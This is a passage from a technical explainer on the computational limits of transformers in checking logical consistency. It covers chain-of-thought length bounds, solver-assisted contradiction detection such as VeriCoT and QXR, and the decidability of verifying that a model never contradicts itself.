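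That length is at most p·2^(p+1) tokens, or about 42 million for 20 statements. Typical chains are far shorter. Pan and colleagues tested the network on random sets of clauses with 4 to 20 statements, all from the narrow range where consistency is hard to predict. It classified every set correctly and used at most 8p·2^(0.08p) tokens, which is about 485 for 20 statements. If the same formula held for more statements, 100 would take up to about 200,000 tokens, which would fit in some current models' context windows, and 200 would take up to about 100 million. The tests stopped at 20 statements, so the formula may not hold beyond that.

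The weights also have to be set for a maximum number of statements. Softmax always gives some attention to irrelevant clauses, and on larger problems these small contributions add up to errors. Pan and colleagues trained transformers on written searches, and these models also did well on the problem sizes in their training data but failed on larger ones.

### How short can the chain be?

Long chains of thought take a lot of compute, so it matters whether a better model could solve the same problems with only a few tokens. Amiri and colleagues prove that for some problems it cannot, if each attention head selects a single position. To compute the parity of a string, such a model needs a chain that grows in proportion to the string's length.

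The proof extends Hahn's argument about hard attention, which fixes some of the input bits so that every value inside the network depends on at most c of the remaining free bits, for some constant c. The next token depends on what the network's H heads select in each of its L layers, so fixing at most cHL more bits determines that token. If the chain of thought is much shorter than the input, repeating this for each token determines the whole chain, including the answer, and still leaves free bits that could change the parity.

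The ring of same/different claims is a parity problem, so this bound applies to it. The five cups also need a chain of proportional length. For routes in one-way networks, Amiri and colleagues obtain a lower bound that matches the length of their chain up to a constant factor. They also show that a chain made only of dots would have to grow faster than any polynomial in a string's length to compute the string's parity.

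In their experiments, small transformers still succeeded on strings of up to 500 bits when they wrote only every second or third running parity, but began to fail when they wrote fewer. Whenever two commercial reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o1-mini, answered correctly, the length of their reasoning chains grew at least in proportion to the length of the string.

These bounds don't depend on any unproved assumption, but they are proved only for hard attention. In theory, a softmax transformer with log precision can compute parity without a chain. Amiri and colleagues leave open whether more realistic transformers could learn to solve such problems with much shorter chains. For log precision, the known bound is the conditional one. If checking some form of claim is outside TC0, the chain has to grow faster than the logarithm of the input length.

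*Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (Steifer, 2026) proves a bound between these two for softmax attention with constant precision. The model reads n bits and then a position j, and must output the XOR of bit j with the parity of the whole string. A transformer of fixed depth and logarithmic width needs a chain of thought whose length grows at least as fast as some power of n, though the power may be small.

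Steifer also shows that a network with one recurrent layer and two attention layers needs no chain for this task. A recurrent layer reads the text token by token and updates a memory at each step, so it computes sequentially within a single pass. Some recent models, such as Qwen3-Next, mix such layers with attention, and the TC0 bound for fixed-depth transformers does not automatically cover these hybrid models. Recurrent layers alone are not enough here, because their memory must hold at least n − 1 bits to answer a question about any position, and even an unlimited chain cannot make up for a smaller memory.

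### Reasoning in vectors instead of words

A model can also feed its internal vectors back into the network without turning them into tokens, which researchers call *latent* reasoning. The looped transformers from the previous section are one example. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries about 17 bits, while a vector of several thousand numbers can hold many intermediate results at once.

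*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) shows that latent reasoning can evaluate a circuit in fewer steps than written reasoning. Written reasoning computes one gate at a time, so the number of steps is proportional to the circuit's size. Latent reasoning computes a whole level at once, so the number of rounds is proportional to the circuit's depth. A circuit of 1,000 gates on ten levels would take roughly 1,000 written tokens or ten latent rounds. However, the network must be large enough to hold a whole level, and each round in a looped transformer recomputes the vectors for the entire text.

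Xu and Sato trained a looped transformer and a transformer that writes out its reasoning to decide whether a route exists between two points in a 32-point network with one-way links. The looped transformer reached 95.8% accuracy with four rounds and 99% with six. The one that writes out its reasoning reached 81.4% with 16 steps, 88.2% with 32 and 100% with 64.

Written reasoning has an advantage over latent reasoning in tasks where randomness helps. A model that picks its tokens at random can estimate how many solutions some problems have, such as the number of ways to colour certain maps. Under a standard assumption about randomized algorithms, latent reasoning without random choices cannot do this for every such problem. Randomness helps more with estimates than with yes/no verdicts on consistency, where both methods are limited to polynomial time if they run for polynomially many rounds.

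### Does ordinary output count?

A model that writes a long report runs thousands of forward passes before it judges whether the report is consistent. The report counts as a chain of thought under the formal definition, which includes any text the model writes before its answer. Whether the report helps the model reach the right answer depends on what it contains.

The final verdict comes from one pass over the finished text. Models usually store the vectors from earlier passes to save time, but if the model feeds back only tokens, each vector depends only on the text up to that point, and recomputing it would give the same value. The verdict is therefore the same function of the text whether the model wrote the text or someone pasted it in, and the TC0 bound applies to that function. Work done during the writing can affect the verdict only if it is recorded in the text.

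Some reports tell their events in order, and every later claim refers back to that order. A single pass can then compare each claim with the order, which is the easy task of checking claims against a known world. If the 1,000 claims about 200 events come in random order, the report contains no timeline, and the model has to construct one before it answers. In that case, asking for a verdict immediately after a long answer is no better than asking for one without any reasoning.

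### The "Hallucination Stations" argument

Sikka and Sikka (2025) draw a much more pessimistic conclusion in *Hallucination Stations*. A transformer performs about N²·d operations on an input of N tokens with vectors of length d, whatever the input means. One small Llama model, for example, always performs 109,243,372,873 operations on a prompt of 17 tokens. They argue that a model therefore cannot do a task that requires more operations than this, or check another model's solution to it. Their theorem states that if a prompt contains a task of complexity n³ or higher, with n less than N, a language model or an agent built on one "will unavoidably hallucinate in its response". The proof cites the time hierarchy theorem of 1965, which shows that computers can solve more problems when given more time.

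The basic idea is correct as a limit on a single token, because one pass cannot do more work than it has operations. But this limit is well above what consistency checking needs. One pass over the 6,000 tokens about 200 events, with vectors of length 4,096, allows about 150 billion operations, while removing the events one by one takes a few thousand steps. The problem is that a single pass cannot perform many steps in sequence, which counting operations does not measure.

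The theorem also fails as stated, because n can be much smaller than N. One of Sikka and Sikka's examples of a task that takes n³ operations is multiplying two n-by-n matrices. The matrices fill about 2n² tokens of the prompt, so N² is about 4n⁴, which is more than n³. Another example is listing every string of k tokens, which does take exponentially long because the output is exponentially long. They extend this example to counting the strings, but the count is just the vocabulary size raised to the power k.

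The time hierarchy theorem shows that some problems need more than a given amount of time, but it does not show that any particular problem is one of them, or that checking a solution is as hard as finding one. Rūsiņš Freivalds showed in 1977 that a computer can check a matrix product with about n² operations and a small chance of error, by multiplying both sides by a random vector. Sikka and Sikka's main example of verification is the travelling salesperson problem, in which the checker must confirm that a proposed route through n cities is the shortest. They count about 10^17 routes to compare for 20 cities. This task is hard in general, but a method Michael Held and Richard Karp published in 1962 needs only about 420 million steps for 20 cities.

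The limit for a whole response grows with its length, because a model that writes t tokens performs about (N + t)²·d operations. Sikka and Sikka write that they do not believe reasoning models escape their limit, and give two reasons. One is that each step still has the same bounded complexity. That bound does not apply to the whole chain, because Merrill and Sabharwal's construction divides any polynomial-time computation into steps that a single pass can perform. If a Turing machine can do a task in n³ steps, a chain of n³ tokens is enough.

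Their other reason is that real models may write far fewer tokens than hard tasks require, and this one holds. Suppose a task with n = 1,000 needs n³ operations and its description takes about 1,000 tokens. Ignoring constant factors such as d, the response must then have at least 30,000 tokens, and the general construction would use a billion. Any fixed token budget is too small for some tasks, and the worst cases for general clauses probably exceed every practical budget. The same limitation applies to any computer with a time limit, not just transformers.

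N²·d counts only the operations inside the network, so it doesn't limit the work done by outside tools. A model that passes 1,000 before/after claims to a sorting program needs to write little more than the claims. Sikka and Sikka accept that combined systems and groups of models can do more than one model alone, which is hard to reconcile with a theorem that also covers agents. Outside programs are still subject to the limits on all algorithms. If P ≠ NP, for example, no program can quickly check every set of general clauses.

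## Can certificates or outside solvers make the check easier?

A *certificate* is evidence that makes a verdict much easier to check, but for general clauses only the verdict "consistent" is known to have a short certificate in every case. If a set of clauses is consistent, truth values that satisfy every clause are a certificate, and a constant-depth circuit can test them. The verdict "inconsistent" means that no truth values satisfy every clause, and there may be no short way to show that.

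The class coNP contains the problems whose no-answers have short, checkable certificates. If every inconsistent set of clauses had a short certificate of its inconsistency, NP and coNP would be the same class. Most theorists believe that they differ, which is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, because P = NP would make them equal. This asymmetry between consistent and inconsistent sets also affects how researchers mark answers. *The Tell-Tale Trace* (2026) counts a language model's "satisfiable" verdict as correct only if the model also gives truth values that satisfy every clause. An "unsatisfiable" verdict only has to match a solver's, so a lucky guess counts as correct.

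Most of the easier kinds of claim have short certificates for both verdicts. The last column gives the length of the longest certificate a writer may need for n events or statements.

| Form of the claims | Evidence of consistency | Evidence of contradiction | Length of the evidence of contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before/after claims | An order of events | A cycle | n claims |
| Two-option clauses | Truth values | Links from a statement to its denial and back | About 4n links |
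| Parity claims | Truth values | Claims that add up to 0 = 1 | n + 1 claims |
| If-then rules with one conclusion (Horn clauses) | Truth values | A derivation that ends by breaking a prohibition | About n steps |
| General clauses | Truth values | A proof, for example by resolution | Exponential in the worst case for resolution |
| Full first-order sentences | None that covers every consistent set | A proof | No computable limit |

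To check a cycle, a circuit confirms in parallel that each listed claim is in the text and that its later event is the earlier event of the next claim. Each line of a Horn derivation names a rule and the earlier lines that meet its conditions, so the circuit can also check these lines in parallel, even if the writer had to find them in sequence. For parity claims, the circuit needs majority gates to count how often each statement occurs in the listed claims. All these checks are in TC0. The evidence can still be as long as the text, as in the ring of same/different claims, where every claim is part of the contradiction.

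### How long a proof of contradiction can be

*Resolution* is a standard method for proving that clauses are inconsistent. It takes two clauses, one containing a statement and the other its denial, and joins their remaining options into a new clause. For example, from "Ann worked the morning or the night shift" and "Ann did not work the morning shift, or Ben did not", it derives "Ann worked the night shift, or Ben did not work the morning shift". The proof is complete when it reaches a clause with no options left.

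The rota from the first section, with more people than shifts, is a hard case for resolution. Suppose n + 1 people each worked one of n shifts, and no two worked the same one. Each person needs one clause listing the shifts they could have worked. Each pair of people needs one clause per shift to rule out both having worked it. Four people and three shifts give 22 clauses, and 21 people and 20 shifts give 4,221. Theorists call this contradiction the pigeonhole principle, with pigeons for people and holes for shifts.

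The number of clauses in the rota's pigeonhole formula grows only as n³, but the obvious resolution proof that they conflict has a length of about 2ⁿ times a polynomial, according to *P ≠ NP, propositional proof complexity, and resolution lower bounds*. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that every resolution proof of the formula has exponential length, as *Exponential Resolution Lower Bounds for Weak Pigeonhole Principle and Perfect Matching Formulas* (2019) notes. Listing the conflicting clauses does not help either, because the rota is already a minimal unsatisfiable subset, so the list would include every clause.

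The result also limits programs that search for truth values. When a standard solver finds a set of clauses inconsistent, the record of its search amounts to a resolution proof. The same is true of the assume-and-backtrack search that a model can write out in its chain of thought. Both searches therefore take exponentially many steps on large rotas, unless they use another kind of reasoning.

Counting is one such kind. Each of the n + 1 people fills at least one place and each of the n shifts has at most one, so the clauses imply that n + 1 is at most n. A proof system that can add inequalities can show this in polynomially many steps. Parity contradictions also have a short certificate, given in the table, when written as equations, but some need exponentially long resolution proofs when each equation is written as clauses. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under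 Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that such clauses are hard for both solvers and language models because the conflict does not appear in any single formula.

A stronger system may have hard cases of its own. In *An exponential lower bound for the bit pigeonhole principle*, Braun (2026) studies resolution extended with parity reasoning, on a version of the rota that gives each person's shift as a binary number. With n = 2^ℓ shifts and ℓ at least 32, a proof needs more than exp(n/(32768ℓ²)) lines. The smallest rota the theorem covers has about 4.3 billion shifts, and its proof needs more than 10^55 lines. Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow showed in 1979 that NP equals coNP if and only if some proof system has polynomial-length proofs for all inconsistent sets of clauses. Nobody has found such a system or proved that none exists.

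### Attaching evidence while writing

A model could attach a certificate to its own text, such as a numbered list of the events in order or, if it classifies the text as contradictory, a cycle of events each said to precede the next. One forward pass could then check the certificate, even where it could not have determined whether the text was consistent without one.

Producing the evidence is then the hard part. A chain of thought of moderate length is enough to produce it for before/after claims, but for general clauses the truth values may be hard to find and a proof of contradiction may be too long to write. A writer who bases every claim on one imagined situation doesn't have to search for truth values, because that situation is already a certificate that the claims are consistent.

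*Position* (2026) argues for a similar design, in which an unreliable model proposes answers and a sound symbolic program accepts or rejects them. According to the paper, the guarantee is only probabilistic if the checker is itself a trained network. A symbolic checker, however, can only check claims written in a formal language.

### Handing the claims to a solver

Mitchell, Noh and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference*, built ConCoRD, an early system that combines a language model with a solver. In their example, a question-answering model gives three inconsistent answers: a sparrow is a bird, a bird has feet, and a sparrow does not have feet. ConCoRD turns the answers into statements and uses a second model to estimate whether one statement in each pair implies or contradicts the other. A MaxSAT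 solver then chooses the final answers by looking for truth values that satisfy as many weighted constraints as possible.

If the first model gives a statement probability p, accepting it multiplies the score by p/(1 − p). If the second model assigns confidence q to a relation, violating it multiplies the score by 1 − q. Suppose the first model gives "a sparrow has feet" a probability of 40%, and the second assigns 90% confidence to the relation that this follows from "a bird has feet". Once "a bird has feet" is accepted, accepting the sparrow statement multiplies the score by about 0.67 and rejecting it multiplies the score by 0.1, so the solver changes the answer from false to true.

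On 12,636 facts about 85 entities, ConCoRD raised F1, a measure of accuracy, from 0.83 to 0.91 for the smaller of two models and from 0.86 to 0.93 for the larger. The share of relevant logical constraints that the answers satisfied rose from 84% to 92% for the smaller model and from 87% to 95% for the larger. But ConCoRD only compares statements in pairs. Every pair in the cycle of Ann, Ben and Carl is compatible, so the model that compares them should find no conflict and the solver would have nothing to correct.

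A solver can find that cycle if the translation preserves each claim's meaning. Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026), in *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, use a solver this way for models that answer roughly five related questions about one case file, such as a schedule with room capacities. The model answers each question "entailed", "contradicted" or "unknown", then translates that commitment into logic. The solver tests whether all the commitments so far are consistent with the case file. If they are not, it returns an *unsat core*, a subset that already conflicts, and the model gets up to two attempts to revise. If both fail, the system changes the answer to "unknown".

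Across five open-weight models, the share of question sets with jointly consistent answers rose from 46–56% to 88–94%. Taking a majority vote over 20 samples per question reached 53–63% and took longer. Accuracy on individual questions rose by four or five percentage points. Part of the gain in consistency comes from how it was measured, because the measure relies on the same kind of translated commitments that the solver enforces, and an answer of "unknown" commits the model to nothing. However, the share of "unknown" answers stayed between 17% and 19%, so the models did not become more consistent just by declining to answer.

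A solver must also be used to test whether the premises are consistent. Any conclusion follows from inconsistent premises, so testing only whether a conclusion follows will give a positive result without revealing the contradiction. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) describes a small model trained to use the solver Z3. Given twelve facts and twelve rules about seven people, the model found that both a hypothesis and its denial conflicted with the premises. It then tested the premises alone and reported that they were inconsistent.

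### Errors in translation

The main objection to these systems is that the solver checks formulas, which may not mean the same thing as the text. A mistranslation can hide a real contradiction or create a false one. *Fyan* (2026) gives an example of a false contradiction from a mathematics exercise about two permutations that cancel each other out and move no element in common. The translation required exactly one of them to move each element. Applying both would then move every element, so they could not cancel out. The formal premises therefore contradicted each other, although the original ones did not.

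Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCoT*, translate each step of a chain of thought into logic and use Z3 to test whether it contradicts or follows from what is already established. In one of their examples, Charlie was born in 2005, and they add the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year. They write that the solver would reject "Charlie is at most 15" for 2023 as a contradiction. But the premise only implies that Charlie is at most 18, which is compatible with being at most 15. The solver could report the step as unsupported, but the formulas don't contain the contradiction that a human reader sees.

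VeriCoT fully validated 45% of the reasoning chains on logic puzzles, 25% on biomedical questions and 15% on tax law. Answers from validated chains were correct 94% of the time on logic puzzles, compared with 76% for all chains. The corresponding figures were 84% and 81% on biomedical questions, and 87% and 80% on tax law. Passing the check is a useful sign that an answer is correct, but Feng and colleagues state that it cannot guarantee that the original reasoning or its premises are correct.

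Some sentences have more than one correct translation. "Every student read a book" can mean that they all read the same book or that each read some book. If there are several students and the text also says that no book had more than one reader, the text is consistent only on the second reading. *FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) cites audits in which up to 48% of sentences allowed several readings. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) looks for such ambiguity by generating five translations of the requirements and using a solver to test whether they are equivalent.

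Clark and Katz use a program instead of a language model to check translations from English into logic. The program derives possible readings of a sentence from a hand-built English grammar and accepts a model's formula if a solver proves it equivalent to one of them. On 2,000 long sentences paired with formulas, half of which were wrong, the program judged every pair correctly. The best language model tested on the same pairs accepted 99% of the correct formulas but rejected only half of the wrong ones.

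With this check as a filter before a reasoning program, the system correctly answered every question it attempted in three benchmarks. But it attempted only 26%, 70% and 57% of the questions in them, because a single unverified premise blocks a whole problem. The translations came from small models with about four to seven billion parameters, and stronger models would probably make fewer mistakes. Still, if each translation has an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all the translations of a text with 100 claims are right is only 37%.

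*When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation* (Zeevi, Jensen and Strome, 2026) tested how much harder a problem becomes when the model has to work out the formal claims itself. In its puzzles, some of 12 laboratories have recorded every increase as a decrease and every decrease as an increase. Comparing two laboratories' reports of the same experiment shows whether exactly one of them made this mistake. Each puzzle has 24 constraints of this kind, which cannot all hold, and the model must find the one set of mistaken laboratories that satisfies 23 of them.

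| Presentation of the same constraints | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Formal constraints | 90% | 96% |
| Laboratory reports; expected biology favours the second-best assignment | 65% | 27% |
| Laboratory reports; biology favours neither | 77% | 79% |
| Biology-favoured reports, with a request to formalize and a note that two laboratories ran each experiment | 85% | 92% |

The models worked without tools, so these results don't measure a solver's performance. They suggest that recognizing which reports belong together can be harder than solving the resulting constraints. But Zeevi and colleagues saw only the final answers, so they cannot tell whether the models mistranslated the reports or let biological expectations override them.

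### Removing as few claims as possible

QXR, a method from He and colleagues, avoids translation. It uses a language model to judge whether sets of claims are consistent, then finds and removes small conflicts based on the answers, with the goal of keeping as many claims as possible.

QXR finds conflicts with QuickXplain, an algorithm Ulrich Junker published in 2004. Suppose a text has eight claims, and claims 2, 5 and 7 together form its only contradiction. QuickXplain splits the text in half and keeps claims 5 to 8 fixed while it searches claims 1 to 4 for those needed to produce a contradiction. Further halving leaves claim 2. The algorithm then keeps claim 2 fixed and searches claims 5 to 8 the same way, which leaves claims 5 and 7. Checking each half separately would have missed the contradiction because it spans both halves.

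Finding a conflict of k claims among N this way takes at most on the order of k log N questions. No method can do much better when conflicts are small. For example, 100 claims contain 161,700 possible triples, so identifying one hidden triple with yes/no questions takes at least 18 questions in the worst case.

Deleting claims restores consistency exactly when it removes at least one claim from every minimal unsatisfiable subset, or conflict. Finding the smallest such deletion is the *minimum hitting set* problem, which is NP-hard. If the conflicts are {a, b, d}, {b, c, d} and {c, d, e}, deleting d is enough. QXR uses a greedy method, repeatedly deleting the claim that occurs in the most remaining conflicts. For m known conflicts, it deletes at most (1 + ln m) times the minimum number of claims needed to resolve them.

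This guarantee covers only the conflicts found in one round. In the main experiments, QXR treats the whole text as a single group, so each round finds one conflict and deletes one claim from it. In the example, it might delete a, then b, then c, although deleting d would have been enough. If the judge is perfect, the remaining claims are consistent, but with a real model QXR guarantees only that none of the conflicts it found remain intact. QXR also starts by having the model check whether the whole set is consistent, so if the model misses the contradiction there, the search never starts.

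He and colleagues built test sets from VitaminC and FEVER, two fact-checking datasets, and from RAMDocs, a collection of conflicting search results. They compared QXR with asking the same model once for the largest consistent subset. The table gives the range across seven models for the first two datasets and five for RAMDocs.

| Dataset | Claims per set | Valid claims kept after one request | Valid claims kept by QXR |
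|---|---|---|---|
| VitaminC | 24–32 | 57–93% | 96–99.5% |
| FEVER | 20–62 | 78–98% | 95–99% |
| RAMDocs | 30 | 58–84% | 74–99.8% |

Models asked only once usually deleted far more than they needed to, and telling them to think step by step made little difference on a subset of VitaminC. Of the claims QXR kept, 94% to 99% were valid on the first two datasets and 85% to 93% on RAMDocs. But on FEVER, Claude Opus 4.6 kept more valid claims when asked directly than with QXR, 98% against 96%. On RAMDocs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept more valid claims with QXR but also more invalid ones, and its overall score fell slightly.

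Every contradiction planted in the VitaminC sets is between two claims. Comparing every pair in a set of 30 claims would take 435 questions and could in principle find all of these contradictions, but He and colleagues did not run that comparison. The results therefore show that QXR preserves valid claims, but not that it can find contradictions among three or more claims when any two of them are compatible.

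## Can a model's consistency be guaranteed across everything it might say?

No procedure can determine, for every transformer, whether it will ever contradict itself, but designers can build systems that never do. Suppose one user asks a model whether Ann arrived before Ben, and it answers yes. Another user asks the same question in other words, and it answers no. Each conversation is consistent on its own, but the two answers contradict each other. Guaranteeing consistency means showing that no two possible prompts lead to contradictory answers.

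A model cannot check its consistency across all conversations by reading its own context, which contains only one of them. Its answers in the others depend on its weights and on prompts that may not have been written yet. It can answer several phrasings of the same question, but that covers only a few prompts, and the earlier answers may influence the later ones because they are still in the context.

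### The question as a decision problem

Let p be a claim and D a set of prompts that all ask whether p is true, given the same facts. (A prompt that begins "Suppose Ben came first" may rightly get a different answer, so it does not belong in D.) A transformer T asserts p if T(w) = 1 and denies it if T(w) = 0. The problem is then:

Given T and D, are there prompts u and v in D with T(u) = 1 and T(v) = 0?

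Theorists usually study the *emptiness problem*, which asks whether T accepts at least one input, meaning T(w) = 1 for some input w. If D contains every input, a method for finding contradictions also solves the emptiness problem. We first run T on any one prompt. If T accepts it, the answer is yes. If T rejects it, T has denied p once, so it accepts some other prompt exactly when it contradicts itself. Conversely, we can check whether T contradicts itself about p with two emptiness tests, one on T and one on a copy of T with its answers reversed.

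When there are many claims, two answers can contradict each other only if their prompts concern the same claim, so a verifier has to compare two runs of the network. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) explains the standard method, *self-composition*, which joins two copies of the network into one that takes both inputs and returns both outputs. A contradiction between two answers then becomes a property of a single run of the larger network.

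### Transformers that check tilings

*Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) proves that the emptiness problem is EXPSPACE-complete for transformers with unique hard attention, which selects a single position. EXPSPACE is the class of problems solvable with exponential memory, and it contains NEXPTIME. In the paper's model, a layer can restrict attention to earlier positions, and it breaks ties by choosing either the leftmost or the rightmost candidate. The network has no other information about positions.

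The proof uses a puzzle with square tiles that have a number on each edge. The tiles come in a fixed set of types, each available in any quantity, and neighbouring tiles must have the same number on their shared edge. The goal is to decide whether tiles can fill a grid with 2^N columns and any number of rows, with zeros around the outside and a given tile in the last corner. Such a grid can record the run of a program. Each row shows the contents of a memory with 2^N cells, one step after the row before it, and the edge numbers enforce the program's rules. Deciding whether a tiling exists is therefore as hard as any problem in EXPSPACE.

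A text can describe a tiling cell by cell, giving each cell's column number in N binary digits, then its tile, then a separator. Bergsträßer and colleagues construct a transformer, of size polynomial in N and the number of tile types, that makes the following checks:

- Each separator attends to the most recent earlier separator, to check that the column number has gone up by one or restarted at zero.
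- The same comparison shows whether the tile fits the one before it in the row.
- Each separator also attends to the most recent earlier one with the same column number, which belongs to the neighbouring cell in the previous row, and checks that those two tiles fit.
- Further checks cover the outer edges and the final tile.

The transformer accepts only texts that describe a valid tiling, and it accepts all of them, so it accepts at least one text exactly when the puzzle has a solution. Checking a given tiling is easy, but finding out whether one exists can require exponential memory.

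Bergsträßer and colleagues construct transformers of size polynomial in n whose shortest accepted text has at least 2^(2ⁿ) tokens, which is more than 10^308 for n = 10. They obtain these transformers from a program that counts through all numbers with 2ⁿ binary digits. If accepting a text means asserting p and rejecting it means denying p, such a model denies p on every prompt anyone could write but contradicts itself by asserting p on a longer one.

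This hardness result rules out a polynomial-time method without any unproved assumption. Even a model given its own weights in the prompt could not always find the right answer, because a chain of thought of polynomial length can solve only problems in P. Deciding whether two transformers accept the same texts is also EXPSPACE-complete, so checking that an updated model gives the same verdicts as the old one can be just as hard.

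This construction relies on attention choosing the rightmost candidate to locate a cell's neighbour in the previous row. If every layer attends to earlier positions and takes the leftmost candidate instead, the emptiness problem is in NEXPTIME.

### Which restrictions make the problem decidable?

Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, study the same question for transformers whose attention averages over ties and whose position vectors contain the position number i and the sum of the numbers from 0 to i. The problem is undecidable for these transformers, even with log precision. The proof again uses tiles, but they fill a triangle in which each row has one more cell than the row before. Since the rows have no maximum width, a tiling can record a program with unlimited memory. Four layers are enough. The first two work out each tile's row and column, the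 third compares neighbouring tiles, and the fourth collects the results.

That proof left open whether softmax attention has the same problem. Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025), in *The Counting Power of Transformers*, show that it does, even with two layers and no information about positions. They build transformers that accept a text exactly when the counts of its different tokens solve a given polynomial equation. These transformers find each token's share of the text by averaging over it, and they also use averaging to multiply. To multiply a value y by the share of the token a, the transformer keeps y at every position that holds an a, sets every other position to 0, and averages the results in the next layer. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers, so none can decide whether an arbitrary transformer of this kind accepts at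 least one text.

All these theorems concern an answer produced in one forward pass. A model allowed to write a chain of thought of any length can simulate any program, so the question is undecidable for it too.

Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange find that the problem becomes decidable if either the input length is limited or every number in the network has a fixed number of bits. Fixing the bits leaves so few distinct values that a very long text must contain stretches that could be cut without changing whether the transformer accepts it. If the position vectors also repeat after a fixed period, a transformer that accepts any text at all accepts one of at most exponential length, so the problem is in NEXPTIME.

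| Transformer | Limit on input length | Does it accept any text? |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging hard attention, log precision | None | Undecidable |
| Softmax attention, two layers, exact arithmetic | None | Undecidable |
| Unique hard attention | None | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Fixed number of bits, any position vectors | None | Decidable, NEXPTIME-hard |
| Fixed number of bits, repeating position vectors | None | In NEXPTIME |
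| Averaging hard attention | n tokens, n written in binary | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Averaging hard attention | n tokens, n written in unary | NP-complete |

Even with a fixed number of bits, testing a transformer on short texts may not be enough. In *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) describe a one-layer transformer with p-bit numbers that accepts only texts with at least 2^p copies of a certain token. With 16 bits, it rejects every text shorter than 65,536 tokens. They prove that texts of exponential length are always enough to tell two different transformers apart if both round every number to a fixed number of bits. If the rounding does not apply inside attention, no algorithm can compute a sufficient length, even for two-layer transformers.

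### Prompts of limited length

Real models have a maximum prompt length, so an exhaustive search could in principle determine whether a given model ever contradicts itself. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5000 possible prompts of 1,000 tokens, which is too many to check.

If n is the maximum length, a nondeterministic machine can guess two prompts, run the model on both, and compare the answers. This takes polynomial time in n and the size of the model, so the problem is in NP. (Writing n in unary, as a row of n marks, makes the size of the problem reflect the length of the prompts. The binary number for a million has only 20 digits, which is why the problem looks harder when n is written that way.)

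The problem then closely resembles 3-SAT. A network's weights can encode a set of general clauses, and its prompt can give a truth value for each statement. The network outputs "not p" if the values satisfy every clause and "p" otherwise. A shallow circuit is enough to check this. Some set of values always violates a clause, so the network outputs "p" for at least one prompt. It therefore contradicts itself across prompts exactly when some other set of values satisfies every clause.

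*Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (Feng and Stiller, 2026) uses a construction of this kind to study whether any permitted prompt makes a model reveal a secret. Finding such a prompt is NP-complete, and certifying that none exists is coNP-complete. Contradictions have the same asymmetry. Two prompts and their answers are a short certificate that a model is inconsistent, but there is in general no short certificate that it is consistent, unless NP = coNP. The reverse is true for a single text made of general clauses, where consistency always has a short certificate.

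Some architectures are easier to certify. Suppose the last step of a network is one attention head over the whole text, and the earlier layers look only at short stretches of it. The difference between the scores for "yes" and "no" then has the form β + A/B, where A and B are sums over positions and B is positive. It is positive exactly when

βB + A > 0,

and the left side is also a sum over positions. Feng and Stiller can therefore find the prompt with the highest score by dynamic programming, without trying every prompt. With two heads the expression becomes β + A₁/B₁ + A₂/B₂, which no longer splits up this way, and exact certification is already coNP-complete. So is certification for two layers of global attention with one head each.

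A model that chooses tokens at random may give either the right or the wrong answer to the same prompt, so a useful guarantee has to limit the probability of the wrong one. Computing that probability exactly can require counting across all possible random choices. *BEAVER* (2025) describes a verifier that computes guaranteed bounds on this probability for one prompt at a time, but its conclusions about a whole distribution of prompts are statistical.

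### Consistency by construction

A model can be consistent even if its consistency is hard to verify. The theorems rule out a fast method, or any method, that works for all transformers of some kind, but individual transformers can be easy to verify. For example, a network that ignores its prompt and always asserts p is consistent, and this can be verified from its weights.

A more useful design computes every answer from one stored situation. Suppose a system stores that Ann arrived at 9:00, Ben at 9:10 and Carl at 9:20, and answers questions about their order by comparing two of these times. All its answers are true of the same stored times, so no set of them can conflict, however large. This proof covers every prompt, so no search for contradictions is needed. A system that instead stored a separate yes or no for each pair of people would never contradict itself about any one pair, but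 it could still place Ann before Ben, Ben before Carl and Carl before Ann. The stored times may also be wrong, so answers that agree with one another can still be false.

*BeliefBank* (2021) describes an early step in this direction. The system stores a language model's answers, and a solver changes some of them to reduce conflicts with a set of constraints. Some conflicts can remain because the solver balances reducing them against preserving the original answers.

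Salla and colleagues' solver loop comes closer to a guarantee, because it checks each new answer against everything accepted so far. If the case file is consistent to begin with, the stored set stays consistent. But the store covers only the questions about one case file. To cover everything a model says about a subject, all its conversations would have to share one store.

These guarantees apply to the stored formulas, not to the sentences a user sees. If the system interprets "Did Ann get there first?" as a question about the wrong people, it can contradict an earlier answer even though the stored formulas are consistent. The component that interprets questions is usually a neural network itself, so proving that it handles every wording correctly raises the original problem again. Having users choose the two names from menus would avoid this problem, but they could no longer converse freely.

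Verification can also succeed in practice on problems that are intractable in the worst case. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) studies C-RASP, a small programming language that captures much of what transformers can compute. Deciding whether a C-RASP program accepts any text is undecidable in general, but the paper's tool needed at most 300 seconds per benchmark to learn a program from examples and verify it, using existing model checkers. These programs are tiny compared with a language model. For other neural networks, *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (2023) notes that verifiers could not handle one important property of all inputs in 2017 but later methods could, perhaps because trained networks do not use their full combinatorial potential. *Verification of Neural Networks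 (Lecture Notes)* (2026) reports that work on verifying transformers is still sparse.

### What a clean sample shows

Without a proof, developers can test a sample of prompts, which is also how researchers measure contradiction rates. Suppose they draw pairs of prompts independently from a fixed distribution, each pair asking the same thing in two ways. If a share r of all such pairs leads to contradictory answers, the chance that n pairs are all clean is (1 − r)ⁿ. To conclude with 95% confidence that r is below 1%, they need

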